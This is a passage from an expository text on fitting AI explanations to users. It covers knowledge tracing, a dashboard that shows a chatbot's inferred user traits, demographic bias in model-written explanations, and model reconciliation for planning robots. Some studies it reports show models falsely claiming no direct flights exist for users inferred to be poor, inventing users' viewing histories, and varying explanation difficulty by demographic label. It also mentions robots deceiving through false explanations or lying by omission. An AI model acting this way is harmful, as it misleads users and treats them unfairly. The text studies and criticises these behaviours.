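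The pattern has exceptions. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites a study of mathematical argumentation in which worked examples, a standard form of support, were particularly effective for students who already knew more. All of this research is about lessons, so applying it to explanations of AI systems is an inference. The research supports adjusting the amount of explanation to the person, but it doesn't measure how much an expert operator loses by reading one unnecessary sentence.

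The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* defines expertise as knowledge of a specific task, not professional standing. The "experts" in the statistics experiment had only read a better introduction. By this definition, a senior cardiologist can be a novice about how a dosing program works.

### From job titles to probabilities

The easiest user model to build is a stereotype based on role. The system finds out the user's job and assumes that they know and want what people in that job usually do. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) lists the groups that researchers typically distinguish: model developers and data scientists, business decision-makers, regulators and auditors, end users, and people who are affected by a system without using it. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor printed the same text for cardiologists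 and programmers, which even a stereotype this crude would have prevented.

Liao and Vaughan also point out that these groups overlap for language models. A writer who experiments with a model to see which writing tasks it suits is partly a user and partly a developer. People in the same role also differ. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* recommends that teachers assess each learner's stage of development rather than rely on year of study alone.

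A checklist of known concepts can distinguish two accountants, but someone has to write the list. For the rigged-tool explanation, it might have three entries:

- a tool is a separate program that the model can call;
- the model can do short sums without a tool;
- the model's answer does not have to match the tool's output.

The system ticks an entry when the user applies the idea correctly or when the system has explained it. If an answer depends on an unticked entry, the system explains that entry. Ticks are all or nothing, so one lucky remark from the user counts as much as ten careful ones.

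Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from tutoring software, replaces each tick with a probability. It starts from a prior, p, which is the probability that the user knows the concept before the system has any evidence about them. It also uses two error rates. The slip rate, s, is how often someone who knows the concept answers a question about it wrongly, and the guess rate, g, is how often someone who doesn't know it answers correctly. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability:

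after a correct answer: p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

after a wrong answer: ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

Suppose that 30 out of 100 operators know that a model can do short sums without a tool, so p is 0.3. The system tests this with a five-option multiple-choice question, so the chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.2. The chance that someone who knows it slips, s, is 0.1. Of the 30 operators who know it, 27 answer correctly and 3 slip. Of the 70 who don't, 14 guess correctly and 56 answer wrongly. Operators who know it give 27 of the 41 correct answers, so a correct answer raises the estimate from 0.3 to 27 ÷ 41, or about 0.66. They give only 3 of the 59 wrong answers, so a wrong answer lowers the estimate to about 0.05.

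After a wrong answer, the system should explain the concept before using it. Whether 0.66 is high enough to skip the explanation depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let M be the harm from leaving out an explanation that the user needs, and R the harm from giving one that they don't. If p now stands for the updated estimate, the expected harm is (1 − p)M from leaving the explanation out and pR from giving it. Leaving it out is better when p is greater than M ÷ (M + R).

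If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the system can skip the explanation after one correct answer. If leaving a gap is four times as bad as including a redundant sentence, the threshold is 0.8, and the system should still explain after one correct answer. A second correct answer to a similar question would raise the estimate to about 0.90, so the system could then skip the explanation. Help has been found to matter more to novices than its absence matters to experts, which is a reason to set the threshold above 0.5.

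A correct answer to a yes/no question raises the estimate only to about 0.44, because the guess rate is 0.5. Operators will rarely put up with a quiz at work, so the system has to rely on what they type. Someone who uses the term "tool call" correctly may understand it or may have copied it from the screen, so the builder should assume a high guess rate for this kind of evidence.

Knowledge tracing takes a lot of work to set up, because someone has to list the concepts and estimate the error rates from data. The full method also needs the chance that the user learns the concept between questions. A more basic limitation is that a low probability means only that the user lacks a concept. The accountant also believes something false, that the tool does all the arithmetic, and a system that corrects false beliefs has to represent them separately.

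A language model forms an implicit estimate of its user from cues in the conversation and adjusts its answers accordingly. This requires no extra work from the builder, but nobody chooses what the estimate contains, and inspecting it requires access to the model's activations.

### A dashboard of what the chatbot has inferred

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for an implicit estimate of this kind in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They needed conversations with users whose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status they knew. No suitable collection was available, so they generated 13,900 conversations with language models playing the users. They added the beginning of a chatbot remark, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation and recorded the activation at the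 last token.

The researchers then trained a *linear probe* for each category, such as "adolescent" or "older adult". A linear probe multiplies every number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations held out of training.

That accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers trained a second set of probes on activations from the end of the user's own message. While the model wrote an answer, they added a multiple of a probe's weights to its activations, which pushed its estimate of the user towards, say, "older adult" or "adolescent". GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to the setting that produced it, and succeeded on 93% to 100% of the 30 questions for each attribute. The original probes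 read the estimate slightly more accurately but changed the answers less reliably, with success rates of 80% to 93%.

Some of the changes would be hard for a user to notice. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that shows the chatbot's current estimate of all four attributes beside the conversation, with a confidence percentage for each. Every attribute starts as "unknown". Users can correct an attribute by pinning it to a value, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

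Nineteen people used the system to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man who kept getting suggestions for dresses could see why on the dashboard, which showed that the chatbot had wrongly classified him as female.

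Participants also used the controls to answer contrastive questions for themselves. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his status to low and got eight days. Three found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Participants rated how much they wanted to see the estimate at an average of 6.11 on a seven-point scale.

This was a small study of a prototype. Sixteen of the participants were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. Chen and colleagues measured what people thought of the dashboard, not whether they could better predict the chatbot's behaviour. The four attributes are also weak evidence of what a person knows. Even education is a poor guide to whether someone understands tool calls, so a list of concepts would be more useful in a dashboard meant to support explanations.

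Since then, natural language autoencoders have made it possible to read a model's estimate of the user without deciding in advance which traits to look for, whereas a probe for age can detect only age. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in 2026 that the autoencoders' descriptions mention traits a model has inferred, including the user's gender and occupation. These descriptions need checking before a user sees them.

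### Mistaken, biased and invented users

One such trait was the user's native language. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. One message that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before that word, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

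According to the descriptions, the model had concluded that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers guessed that its training data included foreign-language prompts translated into English with their responses left untranslated, and they later found such data. This confirms where the behaviour came from, but not that the model held a view about the user. Šekrst and Geld's objection applies here too. A model trained on that data could have learned to answer a certain style of English in Russian, and its activations might then contain "Russian" without any estimate of who was writing.

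An explanation at the wrong level is harder for a user to notice than an answer in the wrong language, because the user doesn't see the version that someone else would have received. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared those versions for nine language models, using over 17,000 explanations. In the main task, a model saw explanations of one subject at several levels of difficulty, in random order. It had to choose the best one for the experience and prior knowledge of, for example, a "low-income student". In a second task, the model wrote the explanation itself, and the researchers used readability formulas to estimate each explanation's school grade level.

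The difficulty level varied with the student's demographic label in every category Weissburg and colleagues tested, including race, disability, religion and income, but the direction was inconsistent. When GPT-4o chose among existing texts, it gave female students simpler ones than male students, in line with the stereotype, but it gave physically disabled students harder ones than able-bodied students. Both patterns reversed when it wrote its own explanations. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B mostly went against stereotypes in the choosing task. Weissburg and colleagues count both directions as harmful, since a text that is too hard can be as bad for a student as one that is too easy.

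They report the largest bias for income and, on one of their two measures, for disability as well. Those comparisons need some care, because the researchers standardised each score:

Z = (a group's average level − the average for its category) ÷ (the standard deviation within the category)

If a category has two groups with average levels of 3.0 and 3.2, the mean is 3.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the groups score −1 and +1. Groups with average levels of 2 and 4 would get the same scores. The standardised scores therefore show which groups a model treats differently, but not how many levels apart the explanations are.

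The task is also artificial because the prompt gives the model a demographic label but no evidence of what the student knows, which a human teacher would ask about. Weissburg and colleagues reply that language models can infer such traits from students' essays, and in the dashboard study a chatbot inferred them from ordinary conversation.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the choosing task with eight models, most of them newer. On a fairness scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 0.25, GPT-4.1 0.41, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.43, and the much smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B 0.87. Mekky and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do worse in education, but with so few models the evidence is thin. The scores do show that a more capable model is not automatically fairer to its users, though all of these models are at least a year old and the figures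 may not hold for current ones.

A model with no information about a user may also make some up. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss 120b, explain film recommendations under 18 different prompts. Some prompts included the user's viewing history or the recommender's actual reason, and others included neither. When the prompt contained nothing about the user's preferences, the model invented a viewing history or a favourite genre, as did two other models. When the prompt included both the viewing history and a description of how the recommender worked, the model ignored the viewing history.

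The researchers then had 216 people rate explanations from five of these prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. A prompt that described the user as a layperson and asked for transparency got the highest average, 3.63, although it supplied neither a viewing history nor a reason for the recommendation, so its explanations could not have been factually correct about either. Explanations based only on the recommender's actual reason got the lowest average, 3.12. The gaps between the top four prompts were small. Participants were also rating explanations written for other people, and a real user might be quicker to notice an invented favourite genre. Even so, high ratings are not evidence that the user model behind an explanation is right.

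Invented preferences are easy to prevent in principle. A user model should allow the value "unknown", as the dashboard does at the start of a conversation, and the explainer should leave out any claim about the user that depends on an unknown value.

### Automatic adaptation or a setting for the user

These errors are all reasons to let users choose the level themselves. The National Academies committee distinguishes *adaptive* explanations, which the system adjusts to its estimate of the user's needs, from *adaptable* ones, which the user adjusts. The committee treats which to use as an open research question and expects the answer to depend on the situation.

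Automatic adaptation spares users effort, which matters most when they are busy. It can also help people who don't know what they are missing, like the accountant, who has no reason to ask for a more basic explanation because she doesn't realise that her picture of the tool is wrong. A single setting is also too coarse, since someone who chooses "expert" because they know accounting will get an expert's explanation of language models too.

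Users know more about themselves than any system can, and if they enter that information in a setting, the system doesn't have to infer it. Several participants in the dashboard study preferred the dashboard's controls to typing a long description of themselves into every prompt. But one participant thought it might be uncomfortable for a person of low socioeconomic status to have to enter that information themselves.

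For most systems, a mixture of the two seems best. The system can start from a cautious default and show the user what it is assuming, for example "I'm assuming you know what a tool call is". The user can correct the assumption with one click. With optional definitions, the system doesn't have to guess, because experts can skip them and novices can open them. Asking the user a question makes sense only when the estimate is close to the threshold and a mistake would be serious. When the estimate is 0.05 or 0.95, one more answer would rarely change what the system should say.

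Showing users the estimate also raises privacy concerns. Five of the 19 participants in the dashboard study found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, and seven worried about their privacy. Some of them feared companies would use the information for targeted advertising. An estimate of what someone knows and wants would be just as useful for persuading them of other things. Others were glad of the display because they would not otherwise have known how much the chatbot could infer.

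An imbalance underlies these worries. Within six turns, a 2023 chatbot could estimate a stranger's age, gender and education fairly well, while several participants hadn't known that it formed any estimate. As models improve and retain past conversations, they will presumably infer more about their users, without users learning more about them. A dashboard reduces this imbalance but creates a new risk. To display an estimate, the developer has to extract it from the activations and label it, which creates a record that a company can store, sell or lose. Hiding the display wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would still form the estimate and act on it.

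Builders can avoid much of this by recording which concepts the user knows instead of personal traits. "Knows that a model can do sums without a tool" is less sensitive than "low income", and the explanation depends on it. Even a list of concepts can do harm at work, where an employer might read it as a list of what an employee doesn't know. A system that uses the list only for explanations can delete it at the end of the session, unless the user asks to keep it.

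## Choosing which facts to explain

The accountant who misreads the rigged-tool case probably has other wrong ideas about language models, most of them unrelated to why the answer was 491. Even a system that estimates her beliefs well has to decide which ones to correct.

The most exact method for choosing which facts to explain comes from research on robots that plan. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) start from two models. The robot's own model lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost (a number the robot tries to minimize), preconditions (what must be true before the robot can do it) and effects (what it changes). The person has a model of the robot in the same form, but some entries are missing or wrong. The robot picks the plan with the lowest total cost in its own model. If the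 person's model contains a plan with a lower cost, or implies that the robot's plan will fail, the robot seems to the person to be making a mistake.

An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model. It is *complete* if

C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

- π\* is the robot's plan, which is the cheapest one in the robot's own model, Mᴿ.
- M̂ is the person's model after the corrections. Before them, it is Mᴴ.
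- C(π\*, M̂) is what the robot's plan costs according to the corrected model. It is the sum of the costs of the actions, or infinity if the plan would fail.
- C\*(M̂) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal according to the corrected model.

A person who accepts the corrections can no longer find a better plan than the robot's. Every correction must also agree with the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule, the robot could deceive the person with explanations that are false according to its own model.

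### A robot that has to tuck its arm

Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Before it moves, it has to tuck its arm and lower its torso ("crouch"), or it can topple over. Its task is to carry a block to another place, and its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. It can also crouch without tucking, but the plan doesn't need that action because tucking also lowers the torso. If every action costs 1, the plan costs 4.

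The person doesn't know three facts:

- the *arm rule*: moving requires a tucked arm;
- the *crouch rule*: moving requires a crouch;
- the *tuck effect*: tucking also makes the robot crouch.

With three missing facts, there are eight possible explanations, counting the empty one.

| The person learns | Cheapest plan in their model | Its cost | Robot's plan in their model | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
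| nothing | pick up, move, put down | 3 | costs 4 | no |
| arm rule | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | costs 4 | yes |
| crouch rule | pick up, crouch, move, put down | 4 | fails | no |
| tuck effect | pick up, move, put down | 3 | costs 4 | no |
| arm rule, crouch rule | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | fails | no |
| arm rule, tuck effect | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | costs 4 | yes |
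| crouch rule, tuck effect | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | 4 | costs 4 | yes |
| all three | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | costs 4 | yes |

Giving all three facts works, but the arm rule alone is enough to show why the robot tucks. Giving only the crouch rule makes matters worse. The person now expects the robot to crouch, and as far as they know, tucking doesn't lower the torso, so they think the plan will fail.

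The one-fact explanation can also stop working when the person's model of the robot becomes more accurate. Suppose the person has accepted the arm rule and later reads in a manual that moving requires a crouch. They now think the robot must both tuck and crouch, which takes five steps, so its four-step plan seems impossible.

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if the plan remains the best one whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, such an explanation needs two facts, and their paper gives the crouch rule and the tuck effect. The table shows that the arm rule and the tuck effect would also be monotonic. This pair seems better, because someone who knows only the crouch rule and the tuck effect still believes that the robot can move with its arm stretched out as long as it crouches. They could tip the robot over if they drive it themselves.

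The formal condition can't detect this problem because it only tests whether one particular plan looks best. A builder can work around the problem by assigning a penalty to each correction, which the method allows, and giving safety facts low penalties so that the program is more likely to select them.

### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find the shortest complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets. It finds the best plan under each corrected model and stops when the robot's plan is equally good. Ten differences between the models give 1,024 possible sets, each with its own planning problem. On one problem about stacking blocks, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The program saves some time by first trying corrections that concern actions in the robot's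 plan or in the plan the person would currently prefer.

To find a lasting explanation, the program works backwards from the robot's model, looking for the largest set of facts it can leave out, in any combination, without making the plan look wrong. If leaving out a set makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. In the block problems with ten differences, this reduced the number of models to check from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

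How much shorter the explanations get depends on the task. In planetary rover problems, one or two corrections out of ten were enough. Block stacking needed two or three out of ten for a complete explanation and three to five for a lasting one. In delivery problems with five differences, a complete explanation needed four or all five. The rover's lasting explanations were as short as its complete ones, but took more than half an hour to find, while the complete ones took less than two minutes. The researchers created the person's model by deleting preconditions and effects at random, so these figures may not hold for people's real misunderstandings.

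Faster methods exist, but they give up completeness. One replaces the search for a better plan with simple checks, such as whether every step of the robot's plan contributes something. On two delivery problems, it finished in about 36 seconds instead of 100, but it returned three corrections where a complete explanation needs five. Another method lists every difference that concerns an action in the robot's plan, which for Fetch means all three facts. This method can also omit the fact a person needs. It can tell them that the robot's route is open without telling them that the shorter route they had in mind is blocked.

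### How people explain a route

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas on people in a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, using a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot is inside a damaged building, and its commander is outside with a map from before the disaster. Rubble has closed some passages, and collapsed walls have opened others.

In the first study, 22 people played the role of the robot. They saw the real map, the robot's route and the commander's outdated map, and marked changes on the outdated map to show that the route worked and was the best one. Each person explained 12 routes. Twelve participants had no further instructions, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the shortest complete ones.

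People can evidently find the minimal set, but they didn't volunteer it, which is slightly at odds with Miller's finding that people explain selectively. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that participants gave the full lists because they were short enough and nobody was in a hurry. Participants in the first group were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some participants compared the route with particular alternatives or added up the costs.

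In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. However, after a complete explanation the right answer was always "best", so anyone who simply trusted the robot would have got it right, which weakens this evidence. The incomplete explanations are a better test. On some maps they proved only that the route worked, and participants generally recognised this too.

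### Acting as the user expects

A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the person expects. On average in the 2018 study, the robot's best plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 map corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that already looked best on the commander's map needed none but had a cost of 16. The averages come from partly different maps, so they show the direction of the trade-off better than its size.

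*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* combines the two costs, along with a penalty for whatever still looks odd, into a weighted sum. If the explanation leaves nothing odd, the total is the cost of the plan plus the cost of the corrections. Let b be the cost of communicating one correction, measured in the same units as the plan, and treat the three averages as options for a single task:

- best plan: 5.5 + 2.5b
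- compromise: 8.5 + b
- expected plan: 16

The best plan has the lowest total when b is below 2, the compromise when b is between 2 and 7.5, and the expected plan when b is above 7.5. A robot with a good radio link and a commander who has time to listen should therefore take its best route and explain it. If the commander is directing several teams, a detour may add less to the total than an interruption.

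Acting as expected may also be impossible, for instance because a corridor has collapsed. Even when it is possible, it leaves the person's false belief in place. A commander who watches the robot clear a rubble-filled passage won't find out that another corridor is open, and she may later send people the long way round. Acting as expected doesn't remove the need for explanations either. Participants asked for one about a third of the time even when the plan was the best on their own map, partly because the scoring rewarded caution and partly because people can't always see which route is best.

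Sometimes the action itself corrects the belief. If the commander sees the robot drive through a corridor she thought was blocked, nobody needs to tell her it is open.

### Answering the question the user asked

A complete explanation has to show that the robot's plan is at least as good as every alternative. Usually the person has only one or two alternatives in mind, and a contrastive question says which. The condition then becomes

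C(π\*, M̂) ≤ C(π′, M̂) for every plan π′ that the person asked about,

provided that the robot's plan also works in the corrected model. Suppose the commander's map wrongly shows three shorter routes as open. A complete explanation must rule out all three. If she asks only why the robot didn't use the stairs, the robot can answer that the stairs have collapsed. She may then ask about the next route, but she decides when she has heard enough.

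The foil is also evidence about the person's beliefs. Someone who asks why Fetch doesn't simply pick up the block and move doesn't know the arm rule. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a method that uses little more than the foil. It assumes that the person's model is a simplified version of the robot's, with some concepts missing, and adds back the fewest concepts needed to make the foil fail. If it adds crouching, it adds everything in the robot's model about crouching, including the fact that tucking causes it. The robot's plan therefore never seems impossible to the person, whereas it would if they learned the crouch rule alone. If the person holds a false belief rather than lacking a concept, they may still doubt that the plan works, and they have to ask about the steps that look wrong.

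### When the user's model is unknown

The 2017 method assumes that the person's model is already known and is written in the same formal language as the robot's. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) points out that this can lead to wrong assumptions about the person and worse explanations.

If the system is unsure about only a few beliefs, it can look for an explanation that works in every case. Four uncertain facts give 16 possible models, but the system needs to check only two. In the most permissive model, every uncertain fact takes the value that makes the task easier, and the robot's plan has to be optimal. In the strictest model, every uncertain fact makes the task harder, and the plan has to work. Any plan possible in another model is also possible in the most permissive one, so no other model can contain a better plan.

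An explanation that covers every case will often include facts the person already knows. The robot can leave some of these out by first asking what she knows. In one example from the book, the robot asks the commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. She says yes, which means the robot's plan is the best one in every model she might have, so the robot doesn't need to explain anything more. She may still be wrong about other parts of the building, and the book acknowledges that a robot could be accused of lying by omission if it takes advantage of this.

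Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, drop the estimate and let the robot find the relevant differences through dialogue. In their example, block A is on top of block B, and the goal is to have B on top of A. The robot proposes a four-step plan that starts by taking A off. The human replies that the robot only needs to stack B on A. The robot answers that it has to be holding B first. The human then suggests picking up B and stacking it, and the robot says it can't pick up a block that has something on top of it. The human now accepts the four-step plan. The human is also wrong about a rule for unstacking blocks, but this never comes up because it doesn't affect the plan.

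The experiments used a second program in place of human participants. The dialogues took between one and seven rounds and gave the same answers as earlier programs that knew the human's model, but they usually took longer because the planner had to run several times during a dialogue. One problem took 4,124 seconds, all but 4 of them for planning, compared with 23 seconds for the 2017 method. The method also relies on replies that real users would rarely give, such as the best plan in their own model or the exact condition that they think will fail.

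*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) instead uses a language model to predict where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's records of objects and of the world, given those records and the user's question. Nobody has to write out the user's model, and the robot can explain things other than why a plan is best, such as a different starting situation. However, the program no longer tests whether the correction would make the plan look right to the user, so it can't guarantee this. A builder can still check the correction against the robot's records.

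### Listeners who plan imperfectly

The condition also assumes that the person can plan as well as the robot, so that once they have the right facts, they see immediately that no better plan exists. Real people have to work this out, and the order in which they hear the facts can make it easier or harder.

In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) suspected that people revise their plan after each new fact rather than waiting for the end of an explanation. If so, a good order should keep each revision small. The researchers asked people to guide someone out of a damaged nuclear plant by naming the dangerous locations one at a time, and trained a program on the orders they chose. New participants received the warnings in one of three orders and had to find the right way out. With the learned order, 26 out of 27 succeeded, compared with 41 out of 48 with a random order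 and 8 out of 12 when the warnings were ordered by distance from the start.

The groups are small, and the gap between the learned and random orders could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the task as less demanding with the learned order, which scored 42 on a combined workload scale, compared with 52 for the random order and 58 for the order by distance. The researchers kept only 87 of the 163 people they recruited, excluding those who failed a check question or took more than four minutes, so the results provide little evidence about the people who found the task hardest.

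A robot can also spread the facts out over time. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that splits an explanation into parts and gives each one shortly before the action it concerns. In the paper's illustration, a voice assistant waits until its owner is about to make coffee to mention that there are no beans, and until he needs to leave to mention that the car has broken down. In a simulated rover task, people found this less demanding than hearing everything at the start. The method suits people who are following the plan as it is carried out, but someone who has to approve the whole plan needs the facts before it begins.

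When a person has the right facts but struggles with the reasoning, another correction won't help. The system can instead show one specific alternative plan and its drawbacks. This doesn't prove that every other plan is worse, but it is much easier to follow than a proof.

### When the system is the one that is wrong

Model reconciliation always moves the person's model towards the robot's. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) defends this by arguing that the explanation comes from the agent's perspective, so it is reasonable to assume that the agent takes its own model to be accurate. That describes the method fairly, but the robot's model may still be wrong, for example because its sensors are faulty. A commander who hears from the robot that a corridor is clear may have learned a minute ago that it collapsed. The robot's explanation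 would still pass the formal test, and it would do more harm the more it persuaded her.

Chakraborti and colleagues mentioned in 2017 that the person might respond by updating the robot's model. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) formalizes this in an account that distinguishes what is true from what an agent knows, allows the agent to have false beliefs, and lets the user correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) turns the explanation into a structured exchange of arguments, though the goal is still for the user to understand the system's decision.

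A formal framework can record a disagreement but can't determine which side is right. To work that out, the two sides need to know where each belief came from. If a robot says "the corridor was clear when I passed it ten minutes ago", the commander can judge whether her information is newer. Sources and times make an explanation longer, and the search for the shortest explanation doesn't reward including them, so a builder has to add them deliberately.

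### Applying the method to neural networks

Recent work has extended the method to more planners, but the method still depends on an explicit model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies it to systems whose quantities change continuously. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of research on robots, still requires the robot to have a model that the person can interpret. A neural network has no list of preconditions and effects to compare with the user's beliefs, and its output may not be an optimal plan in any sense.

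One option is to build such a list from concepts that users supply. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a system that has a simulator of its task but no readable model. Users name the concepts they care about and give examples of situations where each one does and doesn't hold. The system trains a classifier for each concept and uses the classifiers to build a small model of preconditions and effects. This model only has to be accurate for situations close to the plan or the foil.

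With this method, a system could correctly explain that the user's alternative would have failed because a door was locked. But that is a fact about the task, and the network may have avoided the door for another reason, such as a habit from training. A classical planner doesn't have this problem, because it computes its plan from the same model that supplies the explanation. With a network, someone has to check separately whether the fact influenced the choice, for example by unlocking the door in the simulator and running the network again.

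The way of choosing facts does carry over. A builder can start from claims about the network that have passed such checks. Instead of testing whether the plan is optimal, the builder can use a looser test of whether this user, after hearing the claims, would have expected what the system did. In the rigged-tool case, the foil is 492. If the accountant hears only that a language model can do short sums without a tool, she may still expect it to report the tool's number. If she hears only that its answer doesn't have to match the tool's output, she won't know where 491 came from. She needs both facts and the claim that the model had computed its answer before it called the tool.

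No program can run this test with as much certainty as in the Fetch example, because nobody has a complete model of the accountant or the network. A builder can try it by giving people different subsets of the claims and asking what they would have expected the system to do. If they still expect 492 after hearing all the verified claims, the explanation is incomplete, and the system should tell the user that.

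## Putting the explanation in the user's terms

After a system chooses which facts to give, it has to put them into words, and a small change of wording can make a true claim false. An invented loan refusal illustrates this. The lender's model is one short formula, so anyone can check an explanation of the refusal against it.

The applicant wants €20,000 over five years, which would cost her €400 a month. She takes home €2,500 a month and already pays €600 a month on other debts. She has made two late payments in the past two years and has been in her job for one year. The lender's model calculates

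score = 100 − D − cL + 2T

- D is the percentage of her income that would go on debt payments, including the new loan. Hers is (600 + 400) ÷ 2,500, or 40%.
- L is the number of late payments in the past two years, which is 2.
- c is the number of points each late payment costs. It is 4 if D is 35 or less and 8 if D is higher, so here it is 8.
- T is the number of years in her current job, up to a maximum of 5. Hers is 1.

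Her score is 100 − 40 − 16 + 2 = 46. The lender approves scores of 60 or more, so it refuses the loan.

### One refusal, three explanations

The applicant wants to know why she can't have the money and what she could do about it. Her letter might read:

> We refused your application because this loan would have brought your debt payments to €1,000 a month, out of an income of €2,500. That is too much for someone with two late payments in the past two years. If you had asked for €12,500 over the same period, we would have approved it.

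The last sentence is exact. A loan of €12,500 would cost €250 a month and bring D down to 34. Each late payment would then subtract 4 points, and the score would be 100 − 34 − 8 + 2 = 60.

The loan officer has to answer whatever the applicant asks next, so she needs more of the calculation:

> The score is 46, and the pass mark is 60. The 40% debt ratio took off 40 points, two late payments took off 16, and one year in the job added 2. Each late payment takes off 8 points instead of 4 when the debt ratio is above 35%. The score would have been 54 with only one late payment and 62 with none.

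If the applicant disputes one of the late payments, the officer can see that correcting it would not be enough to get her the full €20,000.

An auditor, by contrast, has to find out whether the model treats applicants properly in general, which can't be determined from one refusal. The auditor needs the formula, the source of each piece of data, the version of the model that was running that day and the results for many other applicants. The jump at 35% deserves particular attention. A person with two late payments loses 8 points as soon as their ratio passes 35%, and the lender should be able to justify this and show whom it affects.

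| Reader | Keeps | Drops | Simplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | her payments, income and late payments; a loan she could have had | points, pass mark, time in job | the jump at 35%, which is hidden inside the €12,500 figure |
| Loan officer | every points total in this case, the jump, some alternatives | other applicants, the reasons for the formula | treats the recorded data as correct |
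| Auditor | formula, data sources, model version, results for many applicants | advice on what to do next | summarises people in averages, which can hide single errors |

### Where simplification becomes falsehood

All three versions leave things out, but that doesn't make them false. An omission is a problem when it leads the reader to a false conclusion about the model. Four sentences that a lender might send show different ways this can happen.

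Without the late payments, the applicant's letter would say only, "Your debts are too high for your income." She would conclude that the lender refuses anyone with her income and debts, but with a clean record she would have scored 62. She would also have no reason to check whether the late payments on her file are correct.

*"You have been in your job for only a year."* This is true, and a longer time would have earned her more points, but it isn't why she was refused. Even five years in the job would have raised her score only to 54.

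*"You were 14 points short, and each percentage point of debt costs one point."* Both statements are correct at a ratio of 40%. Together they suggest that her ratio has to fall to 26%, which would leave room for a loan of only €2,500. She could have borrowed five times as much, because the penalty for her late payments halves as her ratio falls.

*"If you borrow €12,500, we will approve it"* presents a fact about one decision as a promise about the next. If she makes another late payment before she reapplies, her score for the smaller loan will be 56.

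A builder can look for such errors by writing down what a reader is likely to conclude from each sentence, then running the model on cases that test those conclusions. This also works for a neural network, since it only requires changing the inputs. The check covers only the conclusions the builder thought of, so it makes sense to start with the ones the reader will act on.

### What European law requires

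The applicant's letter must also meet a legal standard if she lives in the European Union. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its rating, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", although the score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit.

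The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought this should include her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value. To let her verify this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

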